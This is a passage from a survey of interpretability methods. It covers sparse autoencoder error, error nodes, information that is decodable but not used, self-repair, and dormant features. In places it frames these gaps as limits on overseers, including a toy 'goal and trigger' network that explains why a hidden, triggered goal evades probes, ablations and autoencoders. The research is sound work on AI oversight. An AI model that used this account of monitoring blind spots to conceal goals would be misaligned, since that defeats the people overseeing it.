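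At layer 6, these more realistic errors did nearly as much damage as the reconstructions. Across layers, the damage they did was generally closer to that of the reconstructions than the damage from random errors was, but the remaining gap varied considerably. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappears under the better baseline, which is a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim's results support. Those results also cover only GPT-2 small.

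The reply makes autoencoder errors look less peculiar, but they can still be harmful. The difference between two real activations reflects what distinguishes one piece of text from another. A reconstruction error that does as much damage as a step along that difference is roughly as bad as mixing in content from unrelated text.

A collection of latents also seems to miss something about how real activations behave. In GPT-2, changing a real activation hardly affects the output until the change exceeds a certain size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from latents lacked this plateau of low sensitivity, even though they shared some statistical and geometric properties with real ones. Real activations therefore can't be treated as just "bags of SAE latents".

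### What the remainder may contain

There is good evidence that rare features make up part of the remainder. The linear error shrinks as dictionaries grow, as we would expect if larger dictionaries capture more features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derive a more specific prediction in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. If activations are sums of a few basic features, then with suitable sparsity, larger dictionaries should keep the common features that smaller ones found and add progressively rarer ones.

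They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger ones. In tests on nested concepts, such as places within larger regions, the two largest sizes recovered each level best. All of this work used embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and the internal activations of a model that writes text may behave differently.

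Some rare features almost certainly affect behaviour. For example, a model that answers a question about an obscure street must represent something about that street to produce its answer. But removing these features would barely change the average loss, and researchers cannot ablate a feature they have not found.

Sparse autoencoders may also fail to capture some curved structure. A model might represent the time of day as a position on a circle, so that late evening lies close to early morning. An autoencoder can only combine fixed, straight directions. It can give each short stretch of the circle its own latent, but with few latents active at once, it will only approximate the curve.

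Zaher and colleagues tested whether this could explain the error floor. They fitted separate scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The geometry of a layer's activations predicted how quickly its error fell with dictionary size, and was a better predictor than the layer's depth alone. At the six layers with enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor, the floor tended to be higher where the activations had more local dimensions and curved more.

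In real models, these properties vary together, so Zaher and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary each one separately. The number of dimensions determined how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size. This is evidence that curvature is a cause of the floor, though the evidence in Gemma is still only correlational.

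Curved features could also make rare features harder to find. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models training as allocating latents among features. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and using $n$ latents on a curved feature reduces its error to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, dividing a common curve more finely can reduce total error more than learning another rare feature. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

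They could not establish whether real autoencoders do this. When the features in their toy experiments also varied in strength, extra latents soon stopped helping and the problem disappeared.

Models do use some curved structure. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) recounts work by Kantamneni and Tegmark on how a language model adds numbers. The model's activations encoded a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. Keeping only these parts of the activations preserved much of the model's performance, which is consistent with the model adding numbers by rotating around circles, like the hands of a clock. This shows that curved representations can drive behaviour, but not that the part an autoencoder misses does.

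Mistakes by the autoencoder may account for much of the nonlinear error. It can activate the wrong latents, give them the wrong strengths, or learn slightly wrong directions. Engels and colleagues tested this idea by treating reconstructions as real activations, because they knew exactly which features the reconstructions contained. They then added noise either to these activations or to the autoencoder's output. Their estimate of the autoencoder's mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the output, but only 0.14 with that in the activations. The same approach failed on artificial activations made from random directions, so it may depend on assumptions that real activations don't meet.

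Another of their experiments counts against the idea that the encoder's poor choice of latents is the main cause of the nonlinear error. They kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents. This lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The dictionary's directions may be wrong, or the model's representations may have curved structure that no small set of latents can capture.

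When researchers replace a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the autoencoder's mistakes change the model's output. These mistakes were not part of the model's original computation, so they are not evidence of an undiscovered feature. They may still lead an overseer to misread the features that the autoencoder has found.

Finally, some of the remainder may be noise. Gao and colleagues suggested this as an explanation of the floor because a component with no structure would shrink very slowly as the dictionary grew. Noise is also the candidate least likely to affect the model's output, since small changes near a real activation often have little effect. But none of these experiments isolates noise from the rest of the remainder. Olah also warns that the small residue around a curved feature may look like noise but be essential for keeping the feature's points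 the right distance apart.

### Error nodes

Researchers who trace a particular answer through a model have to include the unexplained remainder in their analysis. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic make attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps that lead from a prompt to the model's next token. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads the residual stream at each layer and uses a few active latents to predict the MLPs' outputs at that layer and later ones.

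"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" reports that its largest transcoders had a normalised error of about 11.5% on a small 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs, the model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

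For a given prompt, researchers make the outputs match the original model's exactly by adding back the part that the features fail to reconstruct, as an error node at each layer and token. An error node feeds into later nodes, but nothing feeds into it, so the graph doesn't show where the error came from or what it means.

Researchers can estimate how much of an answer passes through error nodes by tracing influence backwards from the output. Every path ends at either a token in the prompt or an error node. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence traced back to the prompt and 39% to error nodes. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for partly explained paths, was 80% for the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues also prune their graphs to make them readable, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour.

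These percentages estimate influence within the graph, not the measured effect of removing the error nodes. They also miss some gaps, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter "B" from its place beside the right answer, but not how it worked out that 1945 was right. No error node marks that gap, so even a graph without error nodes could leave out the most interesting step.

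Error nodes sometimes hide nearly everything. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, and the graph included latents related to refusal, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The prompt was unlike the transcoder's training text, which probably explains the poor reconstruction. Unusual prompts like this are often the ones an overseer most wants to understand.

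A project report, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, describes a more direct test on Gemma 2 2B. The model had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The girl that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girl". The researchers scored it on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every part of the circuit set to its average value. The score fell to 0.13 when they set the residual-stream SAE errors at the last word to their averages in all but the last two layers.

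The researchers then restored about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, and the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. So the errors in earlier layers seem to matter largely because the model uses them to produce features that the autoencoders capture in later layers. Removing so many errors might also have disrupted the later layers more generally. But copying in errors from a prompt with a different subject made the other verb form more likely, which suggests that the errors carry information about the subject. The results are preliminary and come from one grammatical task.

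An overseer can use this kind of test to measure how much a known behaviour depends on the remainder, but not to identify the features involved. At least some of the remainder affects what models do, so an overseer can't dismiss it or rule out that it contains a goal. Nobody can yet tell which parts of it matter.

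## Information that is present in activations but not used

Sparse autoencoders miss some information that affects a model's output. Researchers also find information in a model's activations, sometimes with near-perfect accuracy, that has no effect on what the model does.

### Carried, decodable and used

An activation carries information about a property if knowing the activation helps predict the property. This is a very weak condition. A network computes its activations from the prompt, so they carry information about nearly everything the prompt reveals, whether or not that information matters to the network's task.

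Whether a property is decodable depends on the probe as well as the activation. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are each either 1 or −1, and the property is whether they are equal. The activation determines the property, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the information is missing. Conversely, a very powerful probe given only the words of a sentence could learn to work out the grammar, so its success would not show that the network had done so.

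Whether a model uses a feature depends on its later layers, and researchers test for use by changing the feature inside the model. The later layers may ignore information that a probe can read easily. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, Yonatan Belinkov cautions that what a successful probe shows is less obvious than people often assume. Because the later layers are nonlinear, they may also depend on information that a linear probe can't read, although researchers tend to take a low score as a sign that the information is absent.

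### Can a model represent something it doesn't use?

Many philosophers would say that information present in a model's activations does not count as a representation unless the model uses it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

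Harding gives the example of BERT, an early language model, wrongly judging the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. But that mistake could have caused the error only if BERT uses information about parts of speech to judge grammar.

On this view, "represented but unused" is a contradiction. But Harding also notes a thinner sense of "representation", common in machine learning, in which any internal state of a network counts as one. A problem arises when someone shows that a network represents a property in this thin sense and then cites that as an explanation of the network's behaviour.

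*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria depend on the task, so the same activations could represent a property during one task but not another. This makes claims about representation less general, but it is less of a problem for claims about use, because what a model uses can change with the task.

We can call a feature "represented" if it can be decoded from a model's activations or an autoencoder reconstructs it. Saying that the model "uses" the feature is a stronger claim. A represented feature is inert if the model does not use it on the inputs and under the interventions tested. An inert feature is dormant if the model uses it on some other inputs.

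### The same mistake in neuroscience

Neuroscientists made a version of this argument before interpretability researchers did. They often train classifiers on brain scans to work out what a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise what they call the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if a classifier can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Like Harding, they take representation to involve a functional role.

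The best defence of the dictum is that a linear classifier does roughly what a neuron does, since both combine many inputs in a weighted sum. The brain should therefore be able to read whatever the classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between two conditions, including differences the brain never uses.

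The visual cortex provides good examples because neuroscientists know a lot about what its regions do. In one study, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, the region that specialises in motion. Failed decoding can be misleading too. Scans of some face-sensitive regions in macaques did not reveal whose face the animal was seeing, even though recordings from single neurons showed that those regions strongly encode the face's identity.

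Successful decoding also does not reveal the form the information takes. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. This works because the two systems map systematically onto each other, not because both are in use.

If decodable information predicts behaviour, that is evidence that the brain uses it, but not proof. When people judged shapes, researchers could decode the shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex. The information was stronger on correct trials only in the lateral occipital cortex, which suggests that the information there guided people's answers. But unused information can also predict behaviour if it is correlated with information the brain does use. In artificial networks, researchers can test whether information is used much more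 directly, by intervening on the activations.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but they have a similar problem. In 2025, two interpretability researchers argued that methods which decompose one layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations, which help describe how the activations vary, rather than features of the model, which its own computation uses. The argument applies to autoencoders, principal components and individual neurons.

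Part of the mismatch between what a model represents and what it uses comes from the data. Suppose a model receives two numbers and treats them as unrelated, but in every example the pair lies on a complicated curve. The activations will contain some version of the curve, and an autoencoder may devote many latents to a relationship the model never uses. Real text contains many regularities that a model of limited size cannot have learned to use. Explaining the activations completely could therefore be harder than explaining the model.

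Training for sparsity can also produce the wrong features. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder needs only one active latent per object if it has a latent for every combination, but two if it has separate latents for colour and shape. Training for sparsity therefore favours latents for the combinations.

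An autoencoder does not always learn pairings of features instead of the separate features. If three features of each kind were typically active at once, describing every pairing would take nine latents and listing the features separately would take six, so the autoencoder would learn the separate features. The two researchers accept this, but point out that the model still might not use the sparser description.

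### An approximation to x squared

Their last example matters most here, because the unused structure comes from the model's own computation. A network built from ReLU neurons can only approximate a curve by adding up straight pieces. With three neurons, it can approximate $x^2$ as

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-2),$$

which is exactly right at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The activation is the list of the three neurons' values:

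| $x$ | Activation | Output | Reading along (2, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 4 |

These activations span three dimensions, but the next layer reads only one direction, (1, 2, 2). Changes perpendicular to it don't affect the output. For example, adding (2, −1, 0) to the activation at $x = 3$ gives (5, 1, 1), and the output is still $5 + 2 + 2 = 9$.

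The last column shows why decoding can mislead. A probe along (2, −1, 0) gets a different reading for each of the four inputs, so it can identify $x$ perfectly even though that direction has no influence on the output.

Principal component analysis also misses the direction the model uses, (1, 2, 2). Over these four inputs, the direction of greatest variance is about (1, 0.74, 0.33). It accounts for 95% of the variance but lies 36 degrees from (1, 2, 2). Rebuilding the activations from that component alone changes the outputs from 0, 1, 4 and 9 to about −0.6, 1.3, 4.6 and 8.6.

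In a network this small, anyone can find the right direction by looking at the next layer's weights. This would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each function. Every neuron would help compute about 20 functions, and the subspaces for different functions would overlap. A decomposition might find many directions that seem to relate to a task, and researchers could easily mistake them for the ones the model uses.

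### Replies to the argument

Some readers replied that once researchers find a feature, they can check it by steering with it or removing it. This gives evidence about whether the feature has an effect. But nobody knows in advance exactly how the model should behave after the edit, so it is hard to distinguish a true feature of the model from a nearby direction this way.

Another critic argued that a description in human terms is useful even if the model divides things up differently. If an autoencoder finds "red square" where the model has "red" and "square", an investigator still learns which concepts are present and can trace the later computation to work out the rest. The two researchers answered that the same argument would justify using raw neurons, which describe the activations with no error. In their view, the whole task is to find the right description, and anyone who needs the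 later layers to find it has conceded that the activations alone are not enough.

The critic conceded part of this but maintained that a readable list of concepts is much better than a list of neuron values. That seems right and is compatible with the original argument. A list of concepts can help an investigator decide where to look, even if it poorly predicts the effects of editing the model.

The two researchers suggested making more use of the model's weights instead. One reader objected that weights might show that a classifier separates A from B, but not what A and B are, and that the identity of A and B is usually what matters for safety.

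Looking at several layers at once doesn't automatically solve the problem. If a layer merely rotates the curve in the data, a method trained on the activations before and after it will still find the curve. The two researchers agreed, and they also agreed that their examples are not a knockdown argument. The examples show how unused structure can arise, but only experiments can show whether it does so in trained networks. (Some newer methods try to avoid it by training on a feature's effect on the output.)

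### Brackets

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021. In this method, researchers delete a decoded property from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Early work of this kind found that deleting some decodable properties did not change behaviour.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran a more controlled version. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). The strings had 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket still open, known as the top of the stack. It doesn't need the depth, which is the number of brackets currently open, or the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

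The models chose the right bracket type at least 98% of the time when the opening bracket was ten or more positions back. In the base model with 64-dimensional activations, a probe's depth estimates correlated at 0.67 with the true values. In four harder versions of the task, depth probes explained 71% to 89% of the variance. Distance was barely decodable, and its probe had a correlation of 0.35 and a larger squared error than guessing the average.

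Removing the depth direction in the harder versions didn't reduce accuracy. Removing two dimensions associated with distance had no effect in the base model, while removing two random dimensions reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points. In the second layer, at least 98% of the attention from a closing bracket went to its matching opening bracket, which is at the top of the stack. Blocking that link reduced accuracy by 97 points in the harder versions, compared with about 1 point for a random link.

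The models may still use depth or distance somewhere. The ablation may have done no harm because the probes read the final layer's output, and an ablation there would come after the head had already found its bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where the head attends, attention to the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 points. However, removing eight or more of 64 dimensions might disrupt attention whatever those dimensions encode.

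Accuracy also measured only the choice of closing bracket. The procedure that generated the strings always closed a bracket at the maximum depth, so knowing the depth would help a model predict when a bracket must close. This test could not detect that use of depth.

### Counting shapes

In the bracket models, easily decoded information did not affect the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, also found information that was hard to decode but did affect the output. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count the one to ten shapes in simple images until it made no errors. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches and provides the answer.

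In one pair of images, the first showed a square and a rectangle, and the second showed only the same square. Huang and Chang patched the square's activation from the first image into the run on the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2. The square was the same in both images, so its activation must have contained some information about the total number of shapes, but linear probes could not read the total accurately from the shapes' activations at those layers. In the final layers, probes were more than 90% accurate, but patching the activation no longer changed the answer.

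The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes could decode the count from its activations with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying those activations changed the answer only in the final layers.

The architecture explains much of this. The answer comes from the CLS token, so information in a patch cannot affect it once attention stops moving information from the patches to that token. In the middle layers, the count in the CLS token may still be provisional, so later layers can overwrite a copied value with information from the patches. Huang and Chang suggest a similar account but call it preliminary. They tested 20 pairs of images on a single trained model.

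The weak probe results probably came partly from the activations themselves. In tests with three or four shapes, copying middle-layer activations often moved the answer toward the correct total without reaching it. For example, copying the rectangle's activation from an image with three shapes into one with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The activations seem to have contained a rough signal about the total, which the model used despite its imprecision.

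### Hidden Markov models

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary language model, Qwen-3-1.7B, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a symbol from each. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

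They trained linear probes to read this belief from the leading principal components of the activations. Then they took 1,024 pairs of sequences whose beliefs favoured different states and patched the model's activation at the latest symbol. One patch replaced the whole activation, another replaced only its eight leading principal components, and a third made the smallest change needed for the probe to output the other sequence's belief.

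All three patches could move the model's prediction towards the other sequence's. But on sequences with noisy symbols and slowly changing states, none of them worked in the first three layers, not even replacing the whole activation, although the probe could already decode the belief well there. The patch changed only one position in the sequence, so later layers could presumably recompute the belief from the earlier symbols.

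The bigram prediction is a simpler guess based on the latest symbol and what usually follows it. Probes could read it well in every kind of sequence tested. When the latest symbol almost gave away the hidden state, patching the bigram prediction steered the model nearly as well as patching the true belief. When the symbols were noisy and the model had to combine many of them, the same patch had essentially no effect. A researcher who had tested only the noisy sequences would have wrongly concluded that the model never uses the bigram prediction.

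Dai and colleagues also tested OLMo-2-1B, which was worse at predicting the sequences. The belief could be decoded accurately from its activations, but every patch failed, even one that replaced the whole activation. We would expect this if the model had the information it needed but did not use it, although patching one position at a time can't prove that.

### When removing and adding give different answers

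Whether a feature counts as used can also depend on how researchers change it. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked language models questions with premises that contradict common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 of these questions, a linear probe recovered the answer that followed from the premises at least about 97% of the time in all eight models. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

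According to a test by Ding and Zhang, Qwen2.5-7B used information that it appeared to ignore. They found a direction in the model that separated pairs of questions with cause and effect swapped. Erasing it from a late layer removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions in a pair. Erasing a random direction had almost no effect.

But pushing activations along the same direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. The direction was involved in the computation but could not control the answer by itself.

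The two tests also measured success differently. The erasure test used 30 pairs of commonsense questions and measured changes in the predicted probabilities, while the pushing test counted correct answers. A feature can shift the probabilities without changing the answer.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model has to choose between A and B, which are correct equally often. Its final activation is 0 when A is correct and 1 when B is correct. The logit for A is always 0, while the logit for B is −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. The model therefore always answers A, and whenever that answer is wrong, a probe on the activation would give the right one. The information still affects the model's output, however, because the probability of B rises from 12% to 27% when B is correct.

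One experiment looked for lost information in Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. Each prompt paired six names with tasks, added some distracting text and asked for one person's task. One decoder was trained on the final activation and another on the logits for the possible answers. The decoders showed no clear difference on 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong. The experiment was small, but it gives no reason to think that the final step, from activation to logits, discarded the correct answer.

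In a separate set of tests, steering the activation towards the answer the probe had read fixed 174 of 271 model errors, while a random push of the same size fixed 21. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that this doesn't show that the unmodified model uses that direction. A strong push can produce an activation that the model would never reach by itself, and later layers may still respond to it.

### Latents that respond to inputs and latents that change outputs

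Sparse autoencoder latents usually get their labels, such as "mentions of coffee", from a language model that reads texts on which they are active. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) observe in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that this procedure does not depend on what the latent does to the output of the model being studied.

Ronge and colleagues adopt a test with two conditions from the philosopher Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept appears in the input and if manipulating that part changes the concept's role in the prediction. The usual descriptions of what a part represents address only the first condition. When Ronge and colleagues tried to confirm the second by steering Llama 3.1, they succeeded in some cases, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context.

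Arad and colleagues (2025) drew a related distinction between input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model receives, and output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it produces. Choosing features by what activates them can therefore miss the ones that would change the output in the desired way.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a case where a latent's statistical relationship to the output was a poor guide to its effect on the output. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a 34.9% probability of following "In Turkey, people commonly speak". For this task, 39 latents were selected by a method that ranks them by the statistical relationship between their activity and the output. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 40.3%, even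 though this changed the activation only a quarter as much.

Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't tell us how common such cases are. In a broader test on four combinations of model and autoencoder, they took latents whose removal had some effect and tried to predict whether the output would go up or down. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the activation, were right 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from the statistical relationship between a latent and the output. The statistical predictions did poorly partly because the probe read only the last token, so it predicted no effect from latents active only on earlier tokens.

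Recording activations and outputs on more prompts would not necessarily show which information a model uses. Suppose two models have identical activations, and two coordinates of those activations are equal on every prompt. One model outputs the first coordinate, and the other outputs the second. Their outputs are then identical too, so probes and correlations cannot distinguish the models. Setting the first coordinate to zero would distinguish them, because it would change only the first model's output.

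Guo and colleagues prove that ordinary activations and outputs do not determine the effect of an edit that moves outside the directions in which those activations vary, unless researchers can rule out some ways the model might respond. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions, partly because they compared small groups of at most 11 prompts each. Researchers with access to the model can avoid the problem by computing gradients or by making the edit and observing the result.

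Sometimes ablating a latent has no effect because the latent was not active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy network with 22 known features and looked for a latent matching each feature's direction. In a poor autoencoder, all 22 features had a close match, but 17 of the matching latents were never active when their feature was present. The same was true for two features in a well-trained autoencoder and for one of seven matches in a small test on GPT-2.

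Bal calls these latents "causally inert", but they differ from latents that are active and have no effect. Some were useful for steering even though ablating them did nothing. This can happen when two features point in opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so it is active for only one of them, but subtracting its direction from the activation can still produce the other. Ding and Zhang saw the opposite pattern, in which removing a direction had a large effect and adding it had almost none, so neither ablation nor steering can safely replace the other as a test.

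Finally, a latent that affects the output may affect it differently in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latents from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. They used the autoencoder's reconstruction as the baseline so that reconstruction error would not distort the comparison. Few latents changed the logits in a consistent direction.

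The pattern depended partly on the task. Latents associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that varied along a few directions. Latents associated with operations such as copying an earlier word had much more scattered effects, which makes sense because the right output depends on the word being copied. If researchers average the logit changes over many prompts, these effects may largely cancel out, and a latent that matters on every prompt can seem to have no effect.

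## Features that matter only when a copy is removed or a condition is met

A model can depend on a feature even when ablating the feature leaves the output unchanged. This happens when another part of the model does the same job, or when the feature matters only under a condition that the test inputs never meet. We can work through both cases by hand in very small networks.

### Two copies

Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two features, $a$ or $b$, is on. A single ReLU can compute this:

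$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

With both features on, $y = 1$. Setting $a$ to zero leaves $y = 1$, and so does setting $b$ to zero, but setting both to zero gives $y = 0$. A researcher who ablates features one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Gradients don't help either. The ReLU's input is −1 when both features are on, so small changes to either feature don't affect $y$.

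The formula comes from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which tried three circuit-finding methods on a tiny transformer of this kind, and none found both inputs.

One remedy is to start from a run in which both features are off and turn them on one at a time. Either one then changes the output from 0 to 1. But *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that this fails when the output needs both features, because turning on only one does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds that in that case, a search that discards apparently irrelevant parts as it goes may keep only one of the two.

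Brains also have backups. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a part of the mouse cortex that prepares movements. Its activity recovered quickly after researchers briefly silenced it on one side of the brain, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the mouse had to move.

### A goal and a trigger

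Now suppose a network acts on a goal only when a trigger is present:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(g + t - 1).$$

The goal feature $g$ is always 1, and $t$ is 1 only if the input contains the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in the test set, then $y = 0$ on every test input, with or without $g$. Ablating $g$ and $t$ together also gives 0, so the joint ablation that revealed the two copies can't detect the effect of $g$ here. The tester has to supply the trigger, which raises $y$ to 1. Ablating $g$ then returns $y$ to 0.

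The goal has no effect on the test set, but the network uses it on other inputs, so it is dormant. It would also be hard to find by other means. A goal that is always on adds the same vector to every activation, so there are no examples without the goal to train a probe on. The constant vector also adds nothing to the variance, and a sparse autoencoder can absorb it into its constant term instead of representing it with a latent.

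### Self-repair

Large models often compensate for ablations, an effect researchers call self-repair. The best-studied case is GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. Eight backup heads do more of this copying when the name movers are ablated.

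Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects added together. Holding the backups at their normal outputs while removing the name movers lowered the lead by a further 0.57 logits, so the change in the backups caused some of the repair.

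These backups contribute something even in the intact model, but Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. No score based on those measurements could distinguish the two. Their method instead measures the effect of ablating each head with the name movers in place and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1, it scored 0.94 at picking out the backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

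The method requires researchers to know which components to remove first. Removing three other heads did similar damage, but the score fell to 0.40. The results were also weaker beyond this circuit. Across twelve tests on several mechanisms, the method's ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with a separate measure of which heads repaired the damage.

Testing every combination of attention heads isn't practical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form only 10,296 pairs. But the name movers and their backups total eleven heads, and there are about nine quadrillion possible sets of that size. Searching for the most damaging combinations without trying them all partly solves this problem.

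Self-repair occurs in more than one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. For the middle layers, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the resulting drop in the top token's logit. The model compensated this way even though its developers had trained it without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Some researchers had suspected that dropout teaches models to compensate.

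Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models running on ordinary text. They compared how much the correct token's logit fell with how much the head had directly added to it. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this pattern, but the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. On average the repair was incomplete, so ablating an important head usually still had some effect.

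Some self-repair comes from normalisation rather than a spare copy. Before a model computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the activation by its size. Removing a head often makes the activation smaller, so the step scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect, though they regard the figure as very rough.

A later component may also partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the name-completion task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally suppress the predicted name.

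Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair generally works this way. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the effect on the answer. They did not delete these neurons, but moved their values in steps from those for the given statement ($\lambda = 1$) to those for a matching statement with the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right answer. If a component switched on only when the original signal failed, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Most contributions instead followed a line,

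$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is component $r$'s contribution at the midpoint and $\gamma_r$ is its response to the signal. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 components. For 52 of these it was negative, meaning that the component gave more support to the right answer as the signal weakened.

On this account, most "backups" respond to the signal even before an ablation, which only exposes the response. This would make them easier to find than fully dormant ones. The evidence comes mainly from one task and from components that Ahmad and colleagues chose because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth. They also tested ten heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit, and seven fit the linear relationship, all with negative slopes.

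It is unclear how much self-repair matters in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed half of the eligible heads from models of several sizes. When the removed heads included many of those most important for retrieving information, larger models showed less compensation. When the heads were removed at random, there was no clear trend with size.

### Patching that activates an unused direction

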